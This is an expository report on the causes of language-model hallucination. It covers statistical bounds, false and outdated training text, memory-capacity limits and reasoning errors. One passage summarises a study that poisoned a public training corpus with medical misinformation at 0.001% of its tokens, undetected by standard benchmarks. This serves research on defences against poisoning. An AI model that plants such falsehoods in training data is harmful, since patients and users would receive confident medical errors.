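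A rule is worth the space it takes up when it replaces many stored facts. In one of Xu and colleagues' artificial worlds, 128 atomic facts about a single entity generate 4,096 composite ones. Memorising each composite fact separately would take far more space than storing the atomic facts and the rules for combining them.

The mix of training examples also affects which facts the learner accepts. In a second model, atomic facts are numbers scattered around 0, and composite facts are scattered more widely around a higher value θ. The learner fits one bell curve of fixed width to all of them and accepts any number within a distance r of its centre. A larger share of composite examples pulls the centre towards θ. The table shows results from the paper's formulas with θ = 1, r = 0.8, and standard deviations of 0.3 for atomic facts and 0.5 for composite facts.

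| Composite share of training | Atomic facts accepted | Composite facts accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 54% | 58% |
| 75% | 57% | 85% | 58% |

Changing the mixture raises recall for one kind of fact and lowers it for the other, without changing how many false claims the model accepts. Accepting 90% of both kinds requires a larger r, which makes the model accept at least 69% of false claims even with the best mixture. The trade-off is partly built into the example, because a single curve can't have two centres. A language model has far more freedom, so the example shows how a conflict between kinds of fact could arise but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

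Xu and colleagues tested the idea on small language models with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, using three-part statements such as "Alice, father, Bob". The training data included all 24,704 atomic facts, and composite facts made up between 25% and 95% of the total. For each model, they set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false atomic claims that were also accepted. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate mixture, and the mixture mattered less for larger models. When atomic and composite facts were equal in number, raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of the same size accept more false claims.

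This measure mixes failures to remember atomic facts with failures to infer composite ones. The threshold depends on the true fact that the model rates least probable, which may be a composite fact absent from training. A model that remembers every atomic fact but fails to infer who one person's grandmother is would need a low threshold, which would accept false atomic claims. There were also only about four composite training examples per rule with 6,400 rules, compared with more than 1,500 with 16 rules. Some of the increase may therefore reflect rules that the models never learned, rather than atomic facts that the rules displaced.

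### When overlap helps and when it harms

When facts overlap, a model makes fewer errors on facts that fit a pattern and more on exceptions. Suppose a fifth of questions concern people missing from the training text, and a model would otherwise get those wrong and the rest right. If a pattern holds for 90% of people, using it corrects 18% of all answers. If it also makes the model wrong about a quarter of the exceptions it knew, 2% of all answers become wrong. For a pattern that holds for only 30% of people, 6% of answers are corrected and 14% become wrong. Learning strong patterns therefore reduces errors on average, but all the added errors concern people who don't fit them. The gain also depends on the model drawing the inference, and models can fail even to infer "B is A" from "A is B", a failure known as the reversal curse.

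To test whether overshadowing causes an error, a researcher should keep the rarer fact and its number of repetitions fixed in the training data of two models. The first model should also get added statements of a common fact with similar wording, and the second should get the same amount of unrelated text. If errors on the rarer fact rise only in the first model, the similar wording is the cause. Zhang and colleagues run nearly this experiment but don't report the comparison with unrelated text. For correlation, Wang and colleagues make the right change by varying ρ while each person appears equally often. For implication, a researcher should add documents that state only the premises and check whether false answers about the conclusion become rarer.

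Implication and correlation between facts weaken the singleton bound. This follows directly from the bound's definitions, so it is as well established as the theorem. The competition between rules and atomic facts is proved under stated assumptions, but the proof does not give a usable rate for a real chatbot. Overshadowing is known only from experiments. The fitted law describes the data well over the range tested, but no theorem predicts its constants.

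## False, outdated and contradictory training data

The singleton-rate theorems assume that every training statement is true. Web text contains many false statements, and they get there in different ways.

- Repeated myths. Many people write the same falsehood, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.
- Isolated errors. One page misprints a date that other pages give correctly.
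- Deliberate contamination. Somebody plants falsehoods in text that developers are likely to collect.
- Outdated statements. An old article names a mayor who has since left office.
- Contradictory sources. Two histories give different founding dates for a town, so at least one is wrong.

### Why fitting text reproduces its errors

Pretraining improves a model's predictions of what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose a share w of the statements about someone's birthday gives a certain false date, and the rest give the true one. If the model gives the false date probability q, its average loss on these statements is

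−w log q − (1 − w) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q = w. With w = 3%, it is 0.194 bits per statement at q = 3% and 0.300 bits at q = 0.1%. A model with q = 0.1% is more truthful but predicts the training data less well, so training moves it back towards the falsehood.

A model can still be more accurate than its training text if it doesn't give each answer as often as the text does. Suppose a person's birthday appears three times in the text. Each copy has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, and every wrong copy gives the same false date. The table compares a model that samples each date in proportion to how often it appears with one that always picks the more common date.

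| Wrong copies | How often this happens | Error rate when sampling | Error rate when picking the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.27% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.47% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 3% | 0.26% |

Picking the majority among three copies of a fact cuts the error rate by a factor of 11, and with five copies the error rate falls to 0.03%. This doesn't help when a fact is stated only once, because there is nothing to compare it with, or when there are two copies, because any disagreement is a tie.

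These figures hold only if the copies are independent. If one birthday in ten has three copies that all repeat a single original, the majority is wrong about 0.54% of the time, twice as often as before.

Always giving the majority date also makes the model miscalibrated, because the source gives that date only 97% of the time. A developer can get a model to choose the majority date by making it favour its most probable answer, but a base model that samples normally will repeat the misprints.

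Isolated errors also affect the singleton rate. Suppose each of 1,000 famous birthdays appears 100 times, and 3% of the statements give a wrong date picked at random. Few of these wrong dates will repeat, so nearly 3% of the statements make a claim that appears only once. These claims are singletons under the 2024 theorem but not under the 2025 version, which counts questions instead, because each question appears 100 times. The Good–Turing estimate is still correct, since about 3% of the source's next statements will be new claims, but nearly all of these will be new errors. A model that matched the source would therefore produce new wrong dates too.

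### Repeated myths and TruthfulQA

Always choosing the majority answer produces more errors than sampling when most of the training text on a question is wrong. If 51% of the statements on a question repeat a myth, a model that samples answers in proportion to their frequency gives the myth 51% of the time, while a model that chooses the majority answer gives it every time.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high probability under the model's training text. They distinguish these from errors caused by a failure to learn, such as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 instead of 152643. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

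TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Its answers were both false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person.

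Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest wrote that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Two features of the test could produce this trend without imitation. The scoring counts "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful, which favours small models that fail to address the question. Lin and colleagues also selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model had trouble with them. But larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the trend. Larger models also did worse than smaller ones when they rated prepared answers instead of writing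 their own. Imitation is therefore the best explanation for much of the result, although nobody varied the training text to confirm it.

The 58% figure is now out of date. Lin and colleagues report in an appendix that models released soon after their first tests, including some with post-training, did better but still fell well short of the person. Kalai and colleagues cite later studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Bashlovkina and colleagues found that larger versions of PaLM-2 agreed more often with trusted publishers, so the trend with size is not general.

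A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) warn that when test questions get into training data, a model can memorise the answers and appear to hallucinate less than it does.

### Outdated and contradictory statements

A statement that was true when it was written may be false by the time a model repeats it. Suppose 1,000 articles name a town's former mayor as the mayor, and 50 name her successor. A model that ignores the articles' dates and answers in proportion will name the former mayor 95% of the time. Always choosing the more common name raises this to 100%. Learning which sources to trust doesn't help, because every article was correct when it appeared. To answer correctly, the model has to work out which statements are more recent.

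If the new mayor takes office after the training text ends, the text contains no correct answer. The error then has two causes, a missing fact and an outdated one that the model gives in its place. The 2024 theorem covers neither case, because it assumes a world that doesn't change.

Mohsin and colleagues say that models cannot reliably tell lasting facts from temporary ones. They also cite a 2021 study as showing that over half of the facts in fast-changing fields can go out of date within months. That share depends heavily on the choice of facts, since some, such as a person's date of birth, never change.

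Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose contradictions in its training text. If 60% of the text gives one founding date for a town and 40% gives another, a model that samples will change its answer between attempts. Asking again won't expose a myth that nearly every page repeats, because the model will give the same answer each time. Mohsin and colleagues add that the wording of a question can determine which of the contradictory versions the model gives, so a user who suggests one of the dates may get that date back.

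Sources can contradict each other without either being wrong. Two pages may give different populations for a city because only one counts the suburbs. Whether a model that repeats one of these figures is hallucinating depends on which definition of the city the question uses.

### Planted falsehoods and machine-written text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors. This is better evidence of causation than TruthfulQA provides, because the researchers changed the training text and compared the resulting models with uncorrupted ones.

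Such a small share can matter because a model's answer about a subject depends mainly on the text about that subject. If true statements about a subject make up 0.002% of a corpus and false ones make up 0.001%, a third of the text on that subject is false. A model trained on that corpus can therefore make serious errors about the subject, even though 99.999% of the corpus is clean.

The corrupted models scored as well as the others on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical models, so a good score is weak evidence that the training text was clean. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking models' answers against a database of medical relationships. About one in five of the warnings was a false alarm, judging by the method's F1 score of 85.7%.

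Language models can also contaminate the web without anyone intending it. People publish text that models wrote, and developers collect it to train later models. Mohsin and colleagues warn that errors can become entrenched this way, but they don't measure how often it happens.

The effect depends on how much of the training text is machine-written, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 3% of human-written statements are false, and each new model repeats the false share of its training text and adds new errors in another 5% of its statements. If machine-written text makes up a fifth of every new training set, the false share of the training text settles at 4.25%. If it makes up half, the share settles at 8%, and if it makes up four-fifths, at 23%. New human writing keeps the share from continuing to rise. These numbers are illustrative, and the share would be lower if developers filtered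 out machine-written errors.

Machine-written text also makes the majority claim in the training data less reliable. Three pages that took a person's birthday from the same chatbot will share any mistake it made, so their agreement provides no more evidence than one page does.

### Can false text only add errors?

Kalai and colleagues expect false training data to raise error rates. They call this cause "garbage in, garbage out" and don't analyze it formally, because they consider the effect obvious.

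Their Is-It-Valid theorem does not prove this expectation, but it needs only a small change to allow for noise. Let η be the share of the source's statements that are false, and take the valid half of the judging test from the source's true statements. The steps of the original proof then give

error rate ≥ 2(1 − η) × misclassification rate − (valid statements / errors) − miscalibration

For a given misclassification rate, noise lowers this bound slightly. The bound leaves out most of the falsehoods that a model copies, because it gives every possible error the same small weight, so a lower value doesn't mean that noise makes models more accurate.

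Mohsin and colleagues state a bound that does rise with noise. For a model with capacity d, trained on n examples of which a share η is false, they write

expected hallucination rate ≥ η × (1 − O(√(d/n)))

The O term stands for a quantity that shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), up to a constant factor. With more data, the lower bound therefore approaches η. The paper gives no derivation beside this formula, although it proves its theorems on computability and sample size.

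The formula is wrong as a general claim because it assumes that a model reproduces the errors in its training data. Suppose each birthday appears 10,000 times instead of three, again with independent errors in 3% of the copies. The training set is then very large compared with the number of facts, so the formula gives a minimum error rate close to 3%. But a model that picks the most common date for each person will almost never be wrong. The minimum does apply to a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the training text. It also applies to the rate at which a model disagrees with new statements from the same source, since even a perfect model would disagree with 3% of them.

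Mohsin and colleagues also say, citing another paper, that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web scrapes are demonstrably false. Even if that figure is correct, it isn't an error rate for chatbots, because false claims are concentrated in different subjects from people's questions.

Noisy text can reduce hallucination when it adds facts that the rest of the corpus lacks. If we only replace true statements with false ones, a model that answers in proportion to its text will make more errors. But suppose users ask equally often about 1,000 people, and a clean corpus gives the birthdays of 800. A model that guesses the rest is wrong about 20% of the time overall. Now add a directory that lists all 1,000 birthdays, 3% of them wrongly. A model that samples in proportion to the text will be wrong about 3% of the time for the 200 new people and 1.5% for the other 800, whose correct birthdays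 are also in the clean corpus. Its overall error rate will be about 1.8%.

Kalai and Vempala remark that a messy world might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. Their example is documents with several facts, not false data, so the remark doesn't contradict the expectation that corrupting true statements does harm. The directory shows another way messy text could help. A developer who deletes every source with errors may increase hallucination if some facts appear nowhere else.

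### Learning to generate from noisy examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model language generation as a game in which an algorithm learns to generate from examples an opponent reveals, all of which must be valid. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) lets the opponent insert a finite number of invalid ones. An algorithm can still succeed for every numbered list of candidate languages. Because the invalid examples run out, an algorithm that uses only the later half of its examples will eventually use only valid ones.

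Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, allow invalid texts to arrive forever. They prove that success is still possible for every such list if the share of invalid texts falls towards zero, even if the opponent also withholds infinitely many valid ones. Their algorithm ranks the candidates and demotes one each time too many examples fall outside it. It eventually stops demoting the true language but keeps demoting the candidates that don't fit the data.

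The share of falsehoods in web text probably doesn't fall towards zero. If it stays constant, the algorithm's success depends on its list of candidates. Suppose the share is 3% and at most 33 candidates fit the examples, meaning that each excludes at most 3% of them. Together the candidates exclude at most 99% of the examples, so at least 1% belong to every candidate, and the algorithm can safely generate from this overlap.

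This can fail with 34 candidates. Suppose each candidate contains all the whole numbers except every 34th one, and the gaps start at a different number in each. If the opponent lists all the whole numbers in order, only about 2.9% of them are invalid for any one candidate, so the algorithm can't rule any candidate out. But every number is missing from one of the candidates, so any number the algorithm outputs could be invalid.

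Coverage is harder to preserve. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that if invalid texts never stop arriving, however rare they become, the partial coverage that Kleinberg and Wei achieved without noise is impossible for some lists.

Mehrotra and colleagues recover coverage by limiting the order in which the opponent can present the language. They rank its texts from simple to complex and require the nth text presented, if valid, to be among the first M × n in that ranking. If the share of invalid texts falls towards zero, an algorithm can then become error-free and have a range that covers nearly 1/M of the language. They suggest that giving models easier examples first may be crucial when training data are noisy. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their proof concerns an abstract game and doesn't show how much the order matters in real training. None of these results gives a rate of hallucination.

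### What removing duplicates changes

Removing duplicates from training text can greatly change the singleton rate without changing which facts the text contains. In the following example, each article states one fact, and a program deletes all but one copy of any article that appears word for word on several sites.

| Where the facts appear | Statements before | Statements after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 facts, each in one article that appears on five sites | 500 | 100 |
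| 100 facts, each in three separately written articles | 300 | 300 |
| 200 facts, each in one article on one site | 200 | 200 |
| Singleton rate | 200/1,000 = 20% | 300/600 = 50% |

Removing the copies leaves the same 400 facts in the text, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the model has lost any. Which rate is more informative depends on why the copies exist. Good–Turing assumes independent draws, and five reprints of one article are closer to one draw than to five, so the 20% understates how often a newly written article would contain a new fact. But deduplication may also delete independent statements that happen to use the same words, such as entries in two directories. The higher rate then overstates how much is missing.

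Removing duplicates also changes how much weight errors have. If a thousand sites copied a myth word for word, only one copy remains, which helps. But removing duplicates increases errors in the earlier example of three statements about a birthday. If the statements are identical apart from the date, the program merges those that agree, so a two-to-one majority for the true date becomes a tie. The error rate then rises from 0.26% to about 4.4% for a model that picks the majority and breaks ties at random, and from 3% to the same 4.4% for a model that samples.

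### Isolating this cause

To test whether false training text causes hallucinations, a researcher should train three models on different copies of the same documents. One copy is unchanged, one has some true statements replaced with false ones, and one has an equal number of harmless edits, in case editing itself has an effect. Every copy must have the same number of statements about each fact, so that a missing fact can't explain the result. Running the experiment once with false statements that agree and once with false statements that differ also separates the effect of myths from that of isolated errors. For outdated statements, the researcher should compare two copies that are identical except that one includes dates.

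Alber and colleagues come close to this design for planted falsehoods, so the causal evidence is strongest there. The evidence for myths is experimental but less direct. A model that matches its source reproduces, by definition, the source's share of falsehoods. No theorem gives a rate of falsehoods for models that weigh sources, favour the majority or go through post-training, as commercial chatbots may do.

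## Too little memory for the facts

A language model can state falsehoods even if its training text is entirely true and contains every fact that users ask about. This can happen when the model doesn't have enough capacity to store everything in the text.

Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references because of limited capacity, the amount of information about facts that a model of a given size can store. They point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. Papers published in the last day or so are the main exception. The singleton-rate bound therefore has little bearing on invented references. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it has learned.

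One suggestion is to have the model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from its training text. If a database built this way prevents an error, then the fact was in the training text and the model failed to store or retrieve it.

### Memorising facts as a membership test

Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li turn this suspicion into a theorem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They start with a very large set of plausible claims and make a small random subset true and the rest false. The model is trained on all the true claims. Nothing in a claim's content shows whether it is true, so the model has to memorize which ones are. Given any claim, it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim is true. Computer scientists call this problem membership testing.

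With enough memory, a model in this world never has to hallucinate, because it can reject everything that isn't on the list. The theorem describes what happens when the model has too little memory.

A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, solves a similar problem. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses several scrambling functions to turn the item into a few positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again and returns "yes" if those bits are all 1. Every item that was added passes this check. An item that wasn't added usually fails, but it passes if other items happen to have set all its bits.

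When the items on a list are rare among all possible items, any method that accepts every listed item and wrongly accepts a share q of the others needs at least log₂(1/q) bits of memory per listed item. That is 3.3 bits for q = 10% and 6.6 bits for q = 1%, however long the items are.

This formula can be derived using a numbered series of random sets of claims, each of which includes any given claim with probability 1/8. A fixed rule generates the series, so the model doesn't have to store it. A given set contains all n facts with probability (1/8)ⁿ, so we expect to check about 8ⁿ sets before finding one that does. The model then only has to store that set's number, which takes about 3n bits. With 3 bits per fact, the model can therefore accept every fact, but it also accepts an eighth of all falsehoods.

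Forgetting some facts and storing the rest exactly is usually a much worse use of memory than recognising every fact and accepting some falsehoods. Suppose 15,145 of all possible 15-letter strings are true. Storing one of them exactly takes about 57 bits. With 2 bits per fact, a model could store about 3.5% of the true strings exactly and reject all others, or it could recognise every true string and accept a quarter of the false ones. As the number of plausible claims grows, the memory needed for each exact entry grows without limit, while the second option still needs only 2 bits per fact. Guo and Li conclude that a "reverse Bloom filter", which may forget facts but never accepts a falsehood, cannot exist with a fixed amount of memory per fact regardless of the number of plausible claims.

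### Why some falsehoods look exactly like facts

A language model can give intermediate scores, so it might seem able to avoid the problem by being unsure. Guo and Li's rate-distortion theorem, which gives the least memory needed for a given level of error, covers this case too. Let P be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and Q the distribution of its scores on falsehoods. The least memory per fact, in bits, is

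sum over scores x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. The result is exact in the limit where the number of facts grows and their share of all plausible claims shrinks to zero.

They apply it to log loss, which penalizes the model by −ln x for giving a fact the score x and by −ln(1 − x) for giving a falsehood that score. For any amount of memory that is too small, the single best pattern of scores gives all facts the same score, a share q of the falsehoods that score too, and the remaining falsehoods 0. The memory required is again log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

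A score that only falsehoods receive should be 0, because anything higher adds to the loss for no benefit. Each falsehood therefore gets either 0 or a score that facts also get. Spreading the facts over several scores would waste memory that the model could use to exclude more falsehoods, so the facts all get the same score. No threshold can then remove the remaining errors without also excluding every fact.

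The size of the shared score depends on how training weighs the two kinds of mistake. If facts have λ times the total weight of falsehoods, the loss is smallest at

x = λ/(λ + q)

With equal weights and 3 bits per fact, x is 8/9, or 89%. If training instead weighted true and false claims by how common each is, and one claim in a million were true, x would be about 0.0008%. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts. The model will be highly confident in those falsehoods only if training also gives the few facts a total weight comparable to that of the many falsehoods.

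### Tests on random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each of the 30,000 training rounds used all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.58 to 2.18 per true string. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The overlap was clearest when the true strings' scores were close together.

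In the model with one parameter per fact, the scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its losses. When facts and falsehoods had equal weight, that minimum was 1.61 bits per fact, so an ideal model with the same losses would treat 33% of false strings as facts. Giving facts four times the weight lowered the minimum to 1.31 bits and raised this share to 40%. Penalizing missed facts more heavily therefore made the model accept more falsehoods.

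The paper says about 0.3% of the possible strings were true in these runs, which doesn't fit its statement that the strings came from all 26¹⁵ combinations. The inconsistency probably matters little, because the results were almost the same when 3% were true. When 30% were true, the models used 40–45% more information than the minimum.

In the second set of experiments, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 numbers. These were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. Each false ISBN had a real four-digit prefix and a valid final check digit. Across 12 runs, the model's scores carried 14–22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't measurably improve the trade-off between memory and error. In one ISBN run, the model stored 3.44 bits per fact. With that much memory,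 any method that accepts every fact must also accept at least about 9% of the false numbers.

These experiments support the theorem's description of a judge with limited memory. They are less informative about ordinary pretraining, where a model learns to continue text without labelled falsehoods. Some of the "false" ISBNs may also belong to real books outside the chosen 10,000. These count as errors in the experiments' closed world, though a reader would not consider them errors.

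### The information floor

Gengze Xu and colleagues prove a bound that also covers models that fail to recognise some facts. If R is the information in the model's scores about which claims are true, in nats per fact, then

false-positive rate ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α)

The false-positive rate is the share of false claims that the model accepts. Recall, written α, is the share of true claims it accepts. The binary entropy, h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α), is 0 at full recall and 0.69 nats at half recall. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

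| Recall | Floor at R = 1 | Floor at R = 3 | Floor at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 5.0% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 23% | 2.5% | 0.27% |
| 75% | 12% | 0.87% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 0.001% |

For birthdays, a 5% floor on the false-positive rate means that the model accepts about 18 of the 364 wrong dates along with the right one. If it picked one of these 19 dates at random, it would be wrong about 95% of the time. A model can therefore have a low false-positive rate and a very high error rate when a question has many wrong answers.

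The bound holds in the limit where the share of plausible claims that are true approaches zero, which birthdays fit only approximately. Three nats of information can narrow 365 dates to 365/e³, or about 18.2, at best, including the true date. About 17 of these are wrong, so the formula is nearly right at full recall.

The formula fails for birthdays at half recall. Storing one date exactly takes ln 365, or 5.9 nats, so a budget of 3 nats per person is enough to store half of the birthdays exactly, such as those of everyone whose name begins with A to M. The model could then reject every date for everyone else and have a false-positive rate of zero, below the formula's supposed floor of 0.06%. The formula is safe only when the share of claims that are true is far below the floor it gives. It suits references better, because there are vastly more plausible titles than real ones.

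### Abstaining and pruning

The bound already allows for abstention, since a model with less than full recall does not assert some of the facts it was trained on. According to the table, a model with 3 nats per fact could cut its false-positive rate by a factor of 80 if it gave up half of its recall.

But a finished model may be unable to make that trade. Suppose it gives all facts and 5% of falsehoods the same score, the pattern Guo and Li derive. It can then become more cautious only by refusing at random. If it refuses half of the claims it would have accepted, it still accepts 2.5% of falsehoods, about 40 times the floor of 0.06%. To get close to that floor, it would have had to store half the facts well from the start.

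Pruning, which means removing some facts from the training data, leaves more memory for each fact that remains. If a developer removes half the facts and the total memory stays the same, each remaining fact gets 6 nats instead of 3, and the floor for full recall of those facts falls from 5% to 0.25%. The floor of 0.06% is lower because in that case the model can keep whichever half takes the least memory to store. Xu and colleagues report that Jiayuan Ye, Vitaly Feldman and Kunal Talwar showed in 2026 that pruning can improve how models use limited capacity for facts.

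If a developer prunes facts from the training text, the model can only guess or abstain when a user asks about them. Pruning therefore helps most when the developer removes facts that few people ask about and also trains the model to decline questions about them. Without that training, pruning may replace errors caused by full memory with errors caused by missing facts.

How much of a model's memory goes to facts also depends on what else is in the training data. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xinran Gu and others, which mixed random facts with a more complex source of text. Training favors using capacity for whatever reduces the model's loss most per unit of memory, so changing the mixture can abruptly change the share that goes to facts.

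### How much a model can store

To apply the floor to a real model, we need to estimate how much the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when parameters are rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure. They measure how much of a text a model has memorised by how much the model helps to compress it. To exclude general knowledge, they trained models on random sequences of tokens, whose information content they could calculate exactly. As the data grew, the amount the models stored rose, then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from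 16 to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83. The models in this comparison had at most 6.9 million parameters, so applying the result to models a thousand times larger is an extrapolation.

When trained on ordinary text, by contrast, models memorised particular texts until their capacity was full. Morris and colleagues then saw this memorisation decline as the models learned more general patterns. Learning general patterns helps prediction, but they cannot replace the memory of an arbitrary fact.

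*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. It also cites Lu and colleagues' much less optimistic estimate that memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Guo and Li's fine-tuned Qwen models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. So 2 bits is closer to what a model can store under good conditions than to what any given model has stored.

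A rough calculation shows how this could affect references. If there are 100 million publications, a model with 14 billion bits of memory that stored only references would have 140 bits for each. At one bit per character, roughly Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English, that would cover an 80-character title with some room left for authors and a date. But if only 1% of the memory goes to references, each one gets 1.4 bits, and a model that accepts every real reference must also accept at least 38% of false ones. Nobody has measured how much memory actually goes to references, so this calculation shows only that limited capacity could be the cause.

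### Full memory or too little practice

A model can also fail to store a fact while it still has plenty of room. Guo and Li cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles of people. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about almost all of these people. Both models wrote fluent false profiles instead of abstaining.

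Guo and Li present this error as a result of limited capacity, which explains it better in the small model than in the large one. If each profile contains about 50 bits, similar to the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the profiles total 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model could hold about 14 million bits and the large one about 506 million. The large model probably had enough room but saw the rare people too few times to learn about them.

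*Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, describes further evidence that spare capacity isn't enough for memorisation. Models memorised most readily when training was about 10–20% complete, although they had more spare capacity before that. This may be because a model has to learn some language before it can encode a particular sentence. Predicting which sequences a model will memorise remains an open problem.

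### Real facts and external lookup

Guo and Li assume that facts are random, but real facts usually follow patterns. A model that knows an author studies frogs can reject most false titles under that author's name without remembering any of the author's papers. It therefore accepts fewer false claims, but it can't use this knowledge to reject plausible titles about frogs. The theorem still applies to those titles if only memory can separate the real ones from the invented ones.

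A stronger practical objection is that a model can look facts up. A list of 100 million titles of 100 characters each takes about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A program that checks every reference against such a list will catch any title that isn't on it. Guo and Li accept that external memory relieves the limit, as do Xu and colleagues. Their results therefore don't make hallucination inevitable for a system that can look things up, though the system still has to use the list and read it correctly.

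### Separating the two explanations

Comparing a small model with a large one doesn't isolate capacity, because size also affects how well a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 finding that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion. A better experiment would train two models of the same size on the same facts, each repeated equally often. One model would also get many new arbitrary facts, while the other would get the same amount of extra text repeating a small set of facts, which would take up little memory. If false answers about the original facts increased only in the first model, competition for memory would be the cause. The difference should then be smaller when the experiment is repeated with larger models.

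Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Morris and colleagues trained models on random data until the models could store no more, but they measured storage rather than false answers. Guo and Li varied the number of parameters per fact and measured false acceptances, but their models judged strings instead of writing text.

The proof of the information floor assumes that facts are random, memory is limited and true claims are rare. The number of bits that a model stores per parameter is known only from experiment. Limited capacity is still a hypothesis for why models invent references. Smith and colleagues found that larger models give more accurate references, which is consistent with this hypothesis but could also be explained by larger models learning more from each mention.

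## Failures of reasoning and computation

Some questions have answers that the training text never states but that follow from a rule, such as a sum, or from facts the model has stored. Models get these wrong too. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, give an example from GPT-4, which claimed that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. (This is Muru Zhang's group, not the one that studied overshadowing.)

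This report counts reasoning errors as hallucinations, along with errors about missing facts, because a single answer often depends on both memory and inference. If a model is asked which of two authors is older and names the wrong one, it may have misremembered a date or compared the dates wrongly, and the reader can't tell which. There is still a case for separating the two kinds of error, because their remedies differ. A database of facts can supply a missing birthday but won't fix a wrong sum, which needs a calculator.

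Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, since a model that has learned the rule can be both calibrated and correct. A model may still get them wrong because it is of a type that can't represent the rule, the input obscures information the rule needs, the computation takes too long, or one wrong step leads to errors in later steps.

### Rules that a model cannot represent

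Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for models of the wrong type. It builds on their Is-It-Valid theorem, which relates errors in generating answers to errors in judging them. Consider every judge that we could make from one type of model by choosing any parameters and any probability threshold for accepting an answer. Let opt be the misclassification rate of the best of these judges. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × opt − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration

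For multiple-choice questions with C options and no way to abstain, their simpler bound becomes

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

More training data cannot lower opt, which already assumes the best possible parameters.

Their example is a trigram model, which picks each word from the two words before it. Suppose users give these two prompts equally often:

- "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue "her mind".
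- "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue "his mind".

The model's prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability, a, after either prompt, and "his mind" the remaining 1 − a. It is wrong with probability 1 − a after the first prompt and a after the second, so its average error rate is 1/2 for any value of a.

The bound gives the same figure. A judge that can't tell the prompts apart must give "her mind" the same verdict after both, and likewise for "his mind", so it misjudges half the test items. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

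A model of this kind would need the previous eight words to determine whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible sequences of eight words, so its training data could never include more than a tiny fraction of them.

Modern models read the whole prompt and don't have this problem. Kalai and colleagues don't calculate opt for any of them. They also point out that a model may be able to represent a rule and still fit it badly. In that case opt is low, so the bound does little to explain the model's mistakes.

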